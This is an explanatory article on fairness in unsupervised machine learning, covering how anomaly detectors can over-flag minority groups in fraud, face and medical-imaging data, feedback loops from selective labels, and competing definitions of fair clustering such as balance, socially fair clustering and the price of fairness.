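Even with an added feature that does indicate fraud, a detector can give honest members of group B higher scores than fraudsters in group A. Suppose honest people average 0 on this second feature and fraudsters average 5, again with a variance of 1. A fraudster in group A now has an average score of about 26, while an honest person in group B has an average score of about 92. Rescaling each feature by its standard deviation would make these averages nearly equal, at 17.0 for the fraudster and 16.5 for the honest person.

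Some detectors could avoid this problem by dividing the data into clusters and measuring each person's distance from the nearest cluster's centre. With two clusters, groups A and B would each have their own centre and the same average score. But the analyst would have to choose enough clusters, and any group too small to get its own cluster would still score higher, as group B did originally.

### How rarity gets confused with risk

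*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) argues that detectors fail to distinguish statistical minorities (rare kinds of record) from societal minorities (groups defined by attributes such as ethnicity, sex or age). Members of a small ethnic group can be rare in the data without being risky. In the paper's simulation with two groups, the smaller group's scores and flag rate rose relative to the larger group's as the difference in size widened. Proxies for group membership worsen the problem because each one adds to the combinations of features on which a minority can stand out.

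P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, argue that a detector has to model what is mainstream, and mainstream behavior is often that of the majority. They give the example of a driver whose unusual travel patterns lead to a higher insurance quote. The same worry can arise outside unsupervised learning. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), on fraud checks in the Danish welfare system, raises "unusual household, family and residency patterns" as a discrimination concern. A household can be unusual because someone is committing fraud, or because the family comes from a culture where grandparents and cousins live together.

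This argument shows that a high flag rate for a minority is weak evidence that the minority is riskier, because the detector could produce the same rate if fraud were equally common in every group. It doesn't show that all anomaly detection is unfair. A higher flag rate can also reflect a higher base rate of fraud, and Shekhar and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a detector to beat random selection if experts choose features that relate to fraud.

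### When flags become training labels

An unsupervised detector doesn't learn from the results of investigations, so it can't reinforce its mistakes by itself. But organizations often use those results later to train a supervised model. In the worked example, the fraud office would have 50 verdicts, all on members of group B. If the office assumed that everyone it had not investigated was honest, its records would show a fraud rate of 2% in group B and zero in group A, and a model trained on them would learn that group B was riskier. If the office used only the 50 verdicts, it would have no information about fraud in group A.

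Researchers call such verdicts selective labels because an earlier decision determines who gets one. Medicine has long had a version of this problem, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients, which can bias estimates of how accurate other tests are. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a lender or employer that retrains its model only on the people it accepted may be optimizing for the wrong thing.

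Shekhar and colleagues warn that such labels can produce a feedback loop, in which investigators find more fraud in a group because they look for it there, and then look there more. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this kind of loop can occur in a simple model of police patrols. The model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls in two colors, one for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

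Let *x* be the share of balls that belong to area A, and let *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub> be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area. The probability that the next ball added belongs to A is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A+(1-x)\lambda_B}$$

If the two areas have the same crime rate, this probability equals *x*. Nothing then pulls *x* toward a particular value, so it settles at a level that depends on luck and the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If crime is even slightly more common in B, the probability is always lower than *x*, so A's share tends to keep falling. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends all their time in B.

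Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for this case. If reports and the officer's own discoveries carry equal weight, area A gets 46.4% of the patrols in the long run, close to its 47.6% share of the crime. If the officer's discoveries carry nine-tenths of the weight, A gets only 37.6%. A fraud office that learns about fraud mainly through its own investigations is closer to the second case, so its loop could be strong. However, the formula describes a simplified model and rests on the optimistic assumption that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate.

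One remedy is to choose the cases to investigate partly at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that use a supervised model and always investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In the paper's simulations, such an insurer could fail to learn which features indicate fraud, even as results accumulated. The paper proposes choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability, so that a claim at 10% is ten times as likely to be chosen as one at 1%. With this strategy, the insurer appeared to learn the right pattern, though investigators spend some of their time on claims that are probably honest.

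Shekhar and colleagues proved that if a detector flags every group at the same rate and beats random selection, then in at least one group the share of true cases among the people flagged must exceed the group's true base rate. Anyone who treated the flagged cases as a representative sample of the population would therefore overestimate that group's risk, even though the flagging rates are equal.

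### Tests on photographs of faces

The worked example has one feature and two well-separated groups. To study more complicated data, Livanos and Davidson tested an autoencoder and a one-class model on 63,233 photographs of well-known people. The photographs came from CelebA, which is mostly entertainers, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, which also includes politicians, athletes and criminals. The photographs have 111 tags, such as "male" or "gray hair". Testing every tag with both models gave 222 results.

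For each tag, the researchers calculated the flag rates of people with and without it, then divided the higher rate by the lower. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio of 2 means the model flagged one group twice as often as the other. Over 70% of the ratios were below 1.2. Fewer than 2% of the groups fared badly with both models and both collections. These included people tagged as chubby or as having a double chin, and people in hats.

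Most of the large gaps appeared only with a particular combination of model and dataset. On CelebA, the autoencoder's ratio for beards was above 3, while the one-class model's was 1.27. On the other dataset, both models' ratios for beards were below 1.1. For gray hair on CelebA, the one-class model had the higher ratio, at 2.45 compared with 1.05 for the autoencoder. A detector that treats a group fairly on one dataset may therefore not do so on another.

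The gaps were larger on CelebA (average ratio 1.4) than on Labeled Faces in the Wild (1.13), and larger for the one-class model than for the autoencoder. Livanos and Davidson attribute both differences to how narrowly normality is defined. The entertainers in CelebA resemble one another more than the well-known people in Labeled Faces in the Wild do, so there are more ways to look unusual. A one-class model has a single centre, whereas an autoencoder can represent several kinds of normal face.

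The 70% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the tags, such as "mouth slightly open" and "wavy hair", have little to do with discrimination. Some results for sex also seem to conflict. *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), an earlier paper that Davidson co-wrote, found that a one-class model picked out mostly men and people of color as anomalies among celebrities. In its illustration, 20 of the 32 most abnormal faces were tagged as male, compared with 11 of the 32 most normal. Yet the later study's autoencoder had a ratio for sex of only 1.12 on CelebA. The difference may come from the choice of model, or from looking only at the most extreme faces.

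Livanos and Davidson also measured four properties that might explain the gaps. How hard a group was to compress correlated most strongly with unfairness, followed by how much the background varied, how unreliable the tag was and how unequal the group sizes were. The weak result for size is consistent with the argument about rarity, since the formula in the worked example predicts something like it. In that formula, size matters only in combination with how different a group looks, which the study's measure of size ignores. How hard a group is to compress reflects both size and difference. These are correlations across tags, so they do not establish what caused any particular gap.

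### Adding known biases to simulated data

Because nobody knows exactly which biases are present in real data, *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) simulates a fair population and adds biases to it one at a time. The population has two groups of 1,000 people, with the same share of risky people in each. Each person has five proxy features, five that indicate risk and five that are irrelevant. The study changes one group's data in four ways: removing members at random, removing only risky members, making the group's measurements noisier, and having some members misreport their group and alter their proxy features to match.

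They tested four detectors: an isolation forest, an autoencoder, the local outlier factor, and FairOD, which Shekhar and colleagues designed to flag groups at equal rates. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a record with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbors. A score near 1 means the two are similar, and a much higher score means the record is much more isolated than its neighbors.

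Randomly removing members of one group had opposite effects on different detectors. The table shows the results when risky people resembled one another and so formed their own cluster.

| Detector | Flag rate of the shrinking group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Rose | Fewer cuts separate people in thinly populated regions |
| Autoencoder | Rose | The group contributed less to the total training error |
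| Local outlier factor | Fell | The group's risky members became harder to tell from its other members |
| FairOD | Stayed close to the other group's | Training penalizes unequal flag rates |

When the local outlier factor flagged fewer people in the shrinking group, it flagged more honest people in the other group. But it can also give members of a minority higher scores. P and Abraham describe a dataset that is 75% male, with a distance measure that places people of the same sex closer together. An unusual woman then has more men among her nearest neighbors, so her neighborhood looks emptier and she gets a higher score than an equally unusual man.

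The other biases also affected the detectors differently. Noisier measurements of one group did little harm when risky people formed a cluster, but led to more false positives in that group when risky people were scattered. Misreporting split one group into many small clusters. The local outlier factor flagged these clusters so readily that, beyond a certain level of misreporting, it flagged nobody in the other group. FairOD kept flag rates more equal than the local outlier factor did, but still had more false positives in the group with misreporting.

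Ding and colleagues conclude that biased data alone do not explain unfair results. One reason is that different detectors disadvantaged different groups on the same data. Another is that each of the patterns they created could also arise naturally. One group may truly have more varied measurements, or a broad category such as "Asian" may cover many distinct communities. The detector processes the same numbers whether the variety comes from faulty measurement or real differences. Ding and colleagues also proved that, with the isolation forest and the local outlier factor, a difference in how spread out two groups are can lead to unequal treatment even when the groups have the same size and base rate.

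A controversy from 2011 illustrates natural variety. Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names, assuming the names were fake. Such a policy would most affect communities with a wide variety of names, even if the companies' data were perfectly accurate, so cleaning the data would not help.

The simulations were deliberately simple and introduced one bias at a time, so the size of the effects may not carry over to real data. For the three standard detectors, the researchers also chose the settings that gave the best overall performance, which requires knowing who was truly risky. A real fraud office without outcome labels could not do that and might do worse.

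### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow a stronger test, because researchers often know which patients were ill. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained 1,560 models on chest X-rays from three large American collections, using only X-rays whose reports recorded no abnormality. Medical researchers call this unsupervised because it needs no labels for particular diseases, but someone must still have judged the patients healthy.

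The researchers varied each group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images constant. They then scored each group by the probability that a random ill patient from the whole population looks more anomalous than a random healthy member of the group. A higher score means fewer false alarms for healthy people in that group.

A group's score rose almost linearly with its share of the training images. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race, where the score for White patients depended only weakly on their share. A hospital could therefore measure the score at two training mixes and predict it for the rest. In the experiments, these predictions had an average error of about 0.006 for sex and for age.

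In one collection, models trained on equal numbers of men and women still scored higher for men (0.71) than for women (0.60). At those scores, a healthy woman was rated more anomalous than a random ill patient about 40% of the time, compared with 29% for a healthy man. The fairest training mix for sex was 70% female in one collection, 80% in another and 100% in the third. By contrast, the main model showed no significant gap between Black and White patients when the training data were balanced. Models scored higher for older patients in two collections and for younger patients in the third.

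Gaps were larger for some combinations of attributes. When the training set reflected one Boston hospital's patients, the gap between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old. Older women were at a particular disadvantage, which checking sex and age separately would have understated.

Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder for these models to represent. Errors in the test labels could also contribute. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and such labels are known to be least reliable for the oldest patients. Either explanation fits the face and simulation studies better than group size alone does.

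### Brain scans

In the chest X-rays, healthy women were more likely than healthy men to be mistaken for ill. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, found the opposite in brain scans. They trained six algorithms on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89 and measured how much healthy tissue the algorithms wrongly flagged in other healthy people. All six flagged more in men than in women, and more as age increased. Detectors evidently have no general tendency to disadvantage one sex, so a result for one organ is weak evidence about another.

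Frotscher and colleagues think the increase with age probably reflects normal changes in the brain that the algorithms treated as signs of disease. Underrepresentation of older people may also have contributed, since more than half of the training scans came from two projects, one on brain development and the other on young adults. The study did not vary the age mix in the training scans, so it can't separate the two explanations. However, only one of the six algorithms outlined tumors significantly less accurately in older patients.

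The algorithms that performed best overall were among those with the smallest gaps by age and sex. This suggests that accuracy and equal treatment need not conflict in this setting, although six algorithms are too few to establish a rule. Collecting more data looks less promising. When the researchers cut the training set to 92 scans, about 3% of the original, most of the algorithms performed almost as well and had similar false positive rates. This is compatible with the X-ray results, since Meissen and colleagues changed who was in the training data but kept the number of images constant. A hospital that wants fewer false alarms among older patients would probably benefit more from a different mix of scans, or a better algorithm, than from more of the same scans.

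## What can fairness mean when there is no right answer to compare with?

Equal opportunity and equal false positive rates compare a system's flags with the truth about each person. In fraud detection that truth usually exists, even if nobody has investigated the claim. Clustering may have no such truth. If a bank divides its customers into five groups, no investigation could show that a customer belonged in group 3 rather than group 4. Researchers have therefore defined fair clustering by what they can measure, mainly who ends up in each cluster and how well the cluster's centre represents them. These definitions often conflict, and some can leave every group worse off.

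### Why clustering has no right answer

Two clustering programs can divide the same people very differently, and both results can be useful. A shop might cluster its customers by what they buy or by when they shop. *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, who wrote that clustering, unlike classification, "does not have a well defined ground truth". An auditor therefore can't count how many people from each group a program put in the wrong cluster.

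Agreeing on what a good clustering method should do doesn't provide a right answer either, because reasonable requirements can conflict. In 2002 Jon Kleinberg proved that no method can meet three such requirements at once. Scale invariance means that switching from kilometres to miles leaves the clusters unchanged. Richness means that the method can produce any possible division of the cases, given the right distances between them. Consistency means that the clusters stay the same if members of each cluster move closer together and different clusters move farther apart.

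A clustering method can easily meet any two of the three conditions of richness, scale invariance and consistency. A method that keeps joining the nearest cases until *K* clusters remain lacks richness, because it never returns any other number of clusters. Joining all cases less than a kilometre apart violates scale invariance. Joining all cases closer than a tenth of the largest distance in the data violates consistency, because moving one remote cluster farther away raises the cutoff and may merge two other clusters.

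The best compromise depends on what the clusters are for. When a city uses clustering to place schools or fire stations, each person's distance from the centre affects that person directly. When an analyst uses it to look for structure in data, distance only measures how different two records are. As Dickerson and colleagues point out, a low total distance then stands in for what the analyst wants, which nobody has defined precisely.

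### Balance and bounded representation

Chierichetti, Kumar, Lattanzi and Vassilvitskii founded research on fair clustering in 2017 with a notion called balance. If a cluster *C* contains *a* members of group A and *b* members of group B, then

$$\operatorname{balance}(C)=\min\left(\frac{a}{b},\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

A clustering's score is that of its worst cluster. Suppose a bank divides 60 customers from group A and 40 from group B into two clusters of 50.

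| | Group A | Group B | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 45 | 5 | 5/45 = 0.11 |
| Cluster 2 | 15 | 35 | 15/35 = 0.43 |
| Whole dataset | 60 | 40 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

This clustering scores 0.11. The highest possible score is 0.67, which requires both clusters to have the same mix as the whole dataset.

The case for balance is that the bank may treat the clusters differently. If it offers a loan to everyone in cluster 1, the offer reaches 75% of group A (45 of 60) but only 12.5% of group B (5 of 40). With 30 members of A and 20 of B in each cluster, it would reach half of each group, whichever cluster the bank chose. More generally, suppose a group makes up a share *p* of all *n* people and the same share of every cluster. The fraction of that group in cluster *C* is then

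$$\frac{p\,|C|}{p\,n}=\frac{|C|}{n}$$

Since *p* cancels out, the fraction is the same for every group. Any decision the bank makes cluster by cluster therefore satisfies demographic parity.

Perfect balance is demanding and sometimes impossible. In the example, 15 people from each group would have to swap clusters to reach it without changing the cluster sizes. An exact ratio of three to two is possible only if each cluster's size is a multiple of five. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) lets the analyst set a tolerance *λ*, so that a clustering passes if its balance is at least (1 − *λ*) times that of the dataset. With a tolerance of 0.25, the bank's clustering would need a balance of at least 0.5.

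Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, replace the single ratio with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on each group's share of every cluster:

$$l_g\,|C|\;\le\;|C\cap g|\;\le\;u_g\,|C|$$

Here |*C* ∩ *g*| is the number of members of group *g* in the cluster. If the bank required group B to make up between 30% and 50% of each cluster, only 10 people from each group would have to swap clusters. The limits also work when groups overlap, so an elderly Black woman can count toward the limits for age, race and sex.

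Neither notion needs outcome labels, but both need a group label for everyone in the data. Dickerson and colleagues complain that research on fair clustering has largely ignored cases where those labels are missing. The one exception they cite assumes that the analyst knows each person's probability of belonging to each group, and even then it meets the limits only on average.

### How well a cluster represents its members

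Balance can be the wrong goal when clusters are meant to represent their members. *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations* (Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian, 2020) gives the example of electoral districts. Suppose the 60 members of A and 40 members of B support rival parties, and each cluster elects one representative. In balanced districts, A's party would win both seats by 30 votes to 20. The clustering that scored only 0.11 would give each party a seat. Spreading a party's supporters thinly across districts is a form of gerrymandering called cracking.

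Abbasi and colleagues instead compare how far each group is from its centres. Their approach, and a similar one that another team developed independently, is now usually called socially fair clustering. It chooses the centres *S* that minimize the average cost for the worst-off group:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{j\in g} d(j,S)^p$$

Here *d*(*j*, *S*) is person *j*'s distance from the nearest centre, and *p* is 1 for ordinary distances or 2 for the squared distances that k-means uses. The formula minimizes the highest group cost instead of requiring equal costs, because a planner could equalize costs by serving everyone badly.

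Suppose 90 members of group A live at position 0 on a road, 10 members of group B live at position 10, and there is money for one polling place. The table gives average squared distances to the polling place.

| Polling place | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (ordinary k-means) | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Position 5 (socially fair) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The socially fair location helps group B a great deal, but it makes group A worse off and nearly triples the overall average. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much priority the worst-off group should have, an old question in political philosophy that no clustering algorithm can settle.

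The measure also treats a scattered group as worse off than a compact one even if nobody could serve the scattered group better. Abbasi and colleagues therefore propose a relative measure that divides each group's cost by the lowest cost it could have if the planner considered that group alone. They argue informally that a clustering usually can't be fair by both measures unless the groups' lowest possible costs are equal. The conflict resembles the one between calibration and equal error rates, which also arises from underlying differences between groups.

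### Fairness to individuals

Other definitions of fairness compare individuals and need no group labels. Christopher Jung and colleagues proposed that with *n* people and *k* centres, everyone should have a centre within the distance needed to reach their nearest *n*/*k* people. With 100 people and two centres, each person should have a centre at least as close as the farthest of their nearest 50 people. A villager may therefore have a longer journey than someone in a city, because people in the countryside live farther apart.

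Chakrabarti and colleagues proposed a rule based on comparisons with similar people. If *φ*(*j*) is the centre to which person *j* belongs and *S*<sub>*j*</sub> is the set of people similar to *j*, the rule requires

$$d(j,\varphi(j))\;\le\;\alpha\,\min_{i\in S_j} d(i,\varphi(i))$$

With *α* = 2, nobody may be more than twice as far from their centre as any similar person is from theirs. Somebody still has to decide who counts as similar, and that choice can introduce bias, as can the choice of distance measure.

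The rule can also have strange results. Suppose the program must choose its centres from among the people, and two of them are nearly identical. If one becomes a centre, that person's distance to it is zero, and the other's distance exceeds any multiple of zero. Dickerson and colleagues describe a case with one such pair on each side of a fifth person. The natural clusters are the pairs, but the rule forbids them, and the best clustering it allows puts all five people in one cluster centred on the person in the middle.

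### Fairlets and the price of fairness

Ordinary k-means assigns everyone to the nearest centre, so it cannot enforce balance. Chierichetti and colleagues solved this by first dividing people into fairlets, very small groups that already have the required mix. With 60 members of A and 40 of B, the program could form 20 fairlets, each with three members of A and two of B, keeping the people in each fairlet as close together as possible.

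The program then picks one representative from each fairlet, runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on the 20 representatives, and puts everyone in their representative's cluster. A cluster made of *m* fairlets contains 3*m* members of A and 2*m* of B, so its balance is 2/3 however the algorithm groups the representatives. A person's distance from the cluster's centre is at most their distance from their representative plus the representative's distance from the centre. Fairness therefore adds little to these distances when fairlets are compact and much more when they stretch across the data.

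Researchers measure the expense by the price of fairness:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{cost of the best clustering that meets the fairness rule}}{\text{cost of the best clustering without the rule}}$$

Suppose two members of group A live at positions 0 and 2 on a road, and two members of group B live at 10 and 12. Ordinary k-means with two clusters separates the groups. Everyone is 1 unit from their centre, so the total squared distance is 4. The best balanced clustering pairs 0 with 10 and 2 with 12. Everyone is then 5 units from their centre, and the total is 4 × 25 = 100. The price of fairness is the ratio of the two totals, 100 / 4 = 25. If group B lived 10 units farther away, the price would be 100, and it grows without limit as the groups move apart.

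Results on real data are often much better. Bera and colleagues first run an ordinary clustering algorithm, then keep its centres and reassign people to keep them as close to those centres as the limits on each group's share allow. In their experiments, the distance measure they minimised was at most 15% above the optimum. The method may break the limits slightly, by at most three people per cluster when groups don't overlap.

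Computing time is also less of an obstacle than it was, and deciding whether balance is worth pursuing is now harder than computing a balanced clustering. The original fairlet method handled only one attribute with two groups. Mantuano and colleagues' methods allow several attributes, and the fastest of them clustered nearly 2.5 million records in 99.7% less time than a fairlet method designed for large datasets, at a lower clustering cost.

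### Can fair clustering make everyone worse off?

The price of fairness measures the objective that the algorithm minimizes, which may not be what people care about. Dickerson and colleagues model a person's welfare as depending on both the distance from their cluster's centre, which balance ignores, and the outcome that their cluster brings, which socially fair clustering ignores.

In Dickerson and colleagues' first example, two groups live in separate neighborhoods. Ordinary clustering gives people a nearby center, but some clusters contain only one group. Balancing the clusters forces most people in both groups to travel much farther. If the extra distance outweighs any benefit from mixed clusters, both groups are worse off. The researchers think this could happen if a segregated city used balanced clustering to assign children to schools.

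They also prove that a planner can sometimes do better than either rule. In their example, people value both a short journey and a mixed cluster, and with distances in suitable units each person's welfare is

$$(3-\text{distance})+3\times\text{balance of the person's cluster}$$

Each of two regions has equal numbers of people from the two groups. Mixed clusters require journeys of at least 7 units in region 1 but at most 2 units in region 2.

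| Rule | Welfare in region 1 | Welfare in region 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance every cluster | At most −1 | At most 5 | At most 2 |
| Minimize the worst-off group's distance | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Maximize the worst-off group's welfare | 2 | At least 4 | At least 3 |

The last rule mixes the groups only in region 2, where mixing has little downside. This result depends on the assumption that people value a mixed cluster at 3. If they valued it at more than 6, mixing could be worthwhile in both regions. But the example shows that a planner can't choose sensibly between the rules without knowing what people value.

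Balance can also disadvantage one group. In another of the examples, two balanced clusterings have almost the same total cost, but one assigns members of the red group to distant centres and the other assigns members of the blue group to them. The price of fairness is nearly identical for both, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. Researchers almost never report the increase in cost separately for each group, although it would be easy to do.

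Further problems arise when analysts use fair clusters for another purpose. For example, some anomaly detectors flag people who are far from their cluster's centre. After balancing, some people are far from the centre only because the algorithm moved them to another cluster, and they may come mostly from one group. An analyst could avoid this by using ordinary clusters to look for anomalies, as Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge. But that means fair clusters can't safely replace ordinary ones in an existing system.

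These examples are invented, so they show that harm is possible but not how often it happens. The experiments supporting fair clustering have a similar weakness. According to Dickerson and colleagues, most use old public datasets that may not suit clustering, and few show that anyone benefited. The best evidence would come from studies of particular applications, such as one they praise on where to place polling stations in Florida and North Carolina.

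### Must every cluster be balanced?

*Whither Fair Clustering?* (Deepak P, 2020) uses the test case of a job with far too many applicants for anyone to read every application. A program sorts the applications into perhaps hundreds of clusters. A recruiter reads one typical application from each cluster and decides whether to shortlist the cluster, reject it or examine it further, and that decision applies to everyone in the cluster.

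Requiring balance in every cluster makes the problem "needlessly constrained", in Deepak P's words, because it is the final shortlist that matters to applicants. Suppose there are 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and the recruiter shortlists two clusters of ten. One has eight members of A and two of B, and the other has four of A and six of B. Neither cluster has the same mix as the full set of applicants, but together they contain 12 members of A and eight of B, which is 20% of each group.

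A good reply to this objection is that the program has to form the clusters before the recruiter decides which outcome each will get. If the recruiter had shortlisted only the cluster with eight members of A, the shortlist would have included 13% of group A and 5% of group B. Balancing every cluster prevents this disparity whatever the recruiter decides. Balance is more valuable when the decisions are unknown and the stakes are high, and less valuable when it means grouping people who have little in common.

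If the decisions become known as they are made, there are less demanding ways to get the same protection. Deepak P suggests running the clustering again after each decision, with a new target that accounts for who is already on the shortlist. Alternatively, the program could link clusters that are skewed in opposite directions and prompt the recruiter to treat them alike. That would restore parity, but it might force the recruiter to shortlist weak candidates along with strong ones.

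Deepak P also asks who is made worse off when a program adjusts clusters to make them fairer. Methods based on k-means will probably move people at the edges of clusters. If most applicants have either no career break or a long one, those with medium-length breaks are the most likely to be moved, and they may gain or lose. With fairlets, the people most at risk are those with nobody from the other group nearby, since the program pairs them with someone very different. These are predictions based on how the methods work rather than measurements, but they are easy to test.

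Another criticism is that the field defines fairness too narrowly. Most methods divide features into sensitive ones, such as sex, and relevant ones, such as experience, but some features fit neither category. For example, an applicant whose startup failed has a career gap partly because of bad luck. An employer may think it unfair to hold the gap against them but still not want to ignore it completely. A public employer might also want to give weight to need, or to what an applicant achieved with few advantages. Requiring equal proportions of each group in every cluster can't account for any of these considerations.

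The latest methods improve other aspects of fair clustering. Karra, Papanikou and colleagues (2026), in *UniFair*, start from the fact that people near the boundary between two clusters can end up in the other one after a small change in their data. If cluster centres lie at incomes of €20,000 and €40,000, the boundary is at €30,000, so a €200 error could move someone who earns €29,900 but not someone who earns €22,000. When one group tends to live closer to such boundaries, its members face less predictable decisions. The method chooses centres that minimize

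$$\text{clustering cost}+\lambda_1\max_g(\text{cost for } g)-\lambda_2\min_g(\text{distance of } g \text{ from boundaries})$$

where both group measures are averages of squared distances, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the importance of each. Karra and colleagues report that this reduced both kinds of disparity with only a modest increase in clustering cost.

Stability matters most when neighboring clusters lead to very different outcomes, but UniFair gives every boundary the same importance. Mantuano and colleagues likewise apply one tolerance to every cluster. Both methods treat a boundary between getting a loan and being refused one the same as a boundary between two versions of the same advertisement. Dickerson and colleagues' request for methods that account for both distance and outcomes therefore remains unmet.

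### Five criteria for anomaly detection

Anomaly detection, unlike clustering, usually has a right answer, so it makes sense to define fairness in terms of that answer even when nobody has recorded it. Shekhar and colleagues set out five criteria when they designed the detector FairOD to flag groups at equal rates.

| Criterion | Requirement | Needs outcome labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection effectiveness | Flagged people are true cases more often than people in general | Yes |
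| Treatment parity | Knowing a person's group doesn't change the decision, given their other features | No |
| Demographic parity | Every group has the same flag rate | No |
| Group fidelity | True cases are equally likely to be flagged in every group (equal opportunity) | Yes |
| Base rate preservation | Within each group, true cases are as common among flagged people as in the whole group | Yes |

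Demographic parity needs no outcome labels, but it is very easy to satisfy. If a computer flags each person with probability *f*, without looking at their data, then

$$P(\text{flag}\mid A)=f=P(\text{flag}\mid B)$$

Flagging claims at random therefore passes the test. The earlier example had 1,000 claims from each group, with 200 frauds in group A and 100 in group B. Flagging 200 claims at random from each group would find about 40 frauds in A and 20 in B.

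A detector can also flag both groups at the same rate and still treat one much worse than the other. Suppose it flags exactly the 200 fraudulent claims in group A but picks 200 at random in group B. No honest claimant in A is flagged, compared with about 180 of the 900 in B. Shekhar and colleagues call this kind of failure "laziness".

Group fidelity would rule out such a detector, but checking it requires outcome labels. FairOD uses a substitute. It starts with an ordinary autoencoder's ranking of the people in each group and tries to keep the top of each ranking intact while equalizing flag rates. Training minimizes

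$$\alpha L_{\text{error}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{parity}}+\gamma L_{\text{ranking}}$$

The first term in FairOD's loss is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second is the strength of the correlation between anomaly scores and group membership, and the third penalizes changes to the rankings. The constants *α* and *γ* set the terms' relative weights. In tests on six datasets, FairOD brought flag rates close to parity and detected true cases about as accurately as the ordinary autoencoder.

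FairOD's substitute for a right answer is only as good as the original rankings. If the autoencoder ranks people on features unrelated to fraud, FairOD will preserve that useless ranking and spread the flags equally across groups. The researchers could check their results because the six datasets had outcome labels. An office without labels would have to trust the rankings without that check.

Flagging the top 5% of each group separately is a simpler way to get equal flag rates and keep the rankings. Shekhar and colleagues reject it because it uses group membership to decide whom to flag, which violates treatment parity. FairOD needs group labels during training but not when it scores a new person.

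### Why the criteria conflict

Shekhar and colleagues' result about equal flag rates, mentioned earlier, means that a detector can't satisfy detection effectiveness, demographic parity and base rate preservation together. The proof is short. Let *w* be group A's share of the population, and let *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> be the base rates of fraud. Let *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> be the precision in each group, meaning the share of flagged people who are fraudsters. If both groups have the same flag rate *f*, group A's share of the flagged people is

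$$P(A\mid\text{flag})=\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(\text{flag})}=\frac{f\,w}{f}=w$$

The overall precision is therefore *wq*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*q*<sub>B</sub>, and the overall base rate is *wb*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*b*<sub>B</sub>. A detector that beats chance has a precision above the base rate, so

$$w\,(q_A-b_A)+(1-w)\,(q_B-b_B)>0$$

Since *w* and 1 − *w* are both positive, at least one of the brackets must be positive. Precision therefore exceeds the base rate in at least one group, which violates base rate preservation.

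A looser version of the criterion requires only that the ratio between the groups' base rates stay the same among flagged people. A detector can meet this version, but both rates are then too high by the same factor. In the claims example, suppose a detector flags 200 claims from each group, of which 120 are fraudulent in A and 60 in B. Fraud is still twice as common in A as in B, but the rates among flagged claims are 60% and 30% instead of 20% and 10%.

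That detector also catches 60% of the fraud in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity as well as demographic parity. But it flags a larger share of honest claims in B (140 of 900, or 16%) than in A (80 of 800, or 10%), because equal flag rates require it to flag as many claims in B as in A, even though B has less fraud.

Base rate preservation is a questionable goal, which makes the proof less troubling. If a detector's precision equals the base rate in a group, it does no better than picking people at random from that group. It could still beat chance overall by flagging more people from the group with more fraud. Picking 400 claims at random from group A alone would find about 80 frauds, a precision of 20% compared with an overall base rate of 15%. Such a system would preserve group A's base rate while judging people purely by their group. Shekhar and colleagues leave the criterion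 out of FairOD, and the warning not to treat flagged cases as a fair sample of the population achieves most of what the criterion is for.

### Conflicting notions in healthcare

The lack of a right answer is especially awkward in medicine, where researchers use clustering to look for subtypes of disease. *Rethinking fairness in unsupervised healthcare AI* (2026), by Malek Adouani, Djillali Annane and Zaineb Chelly Dagdia, reviews the research on fairness in this area. An announcement from the THUNDER research project, *Paper accepted in Journal of Biomedical Informatics!* (2026), describes the field as "emerging but conceptually unsettled".

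The review divides existing approaches into five families: individual fairness, performance dependence, welfare-anchored approaches, approaches based on statistical inference, and representation parity. Balance fits best under representation parity, and Dickerson and colleagues' proposal to maximize the worst-off group's welfare resembles the welfare-anchored approaches. Adouani and colleagues found that the families rest on different and sometimes incompatible ideas of equity. Researchers also often chose a notion of fairness without connecting it to a clinical or ethical aim, and made little use of clinicians' expertise.

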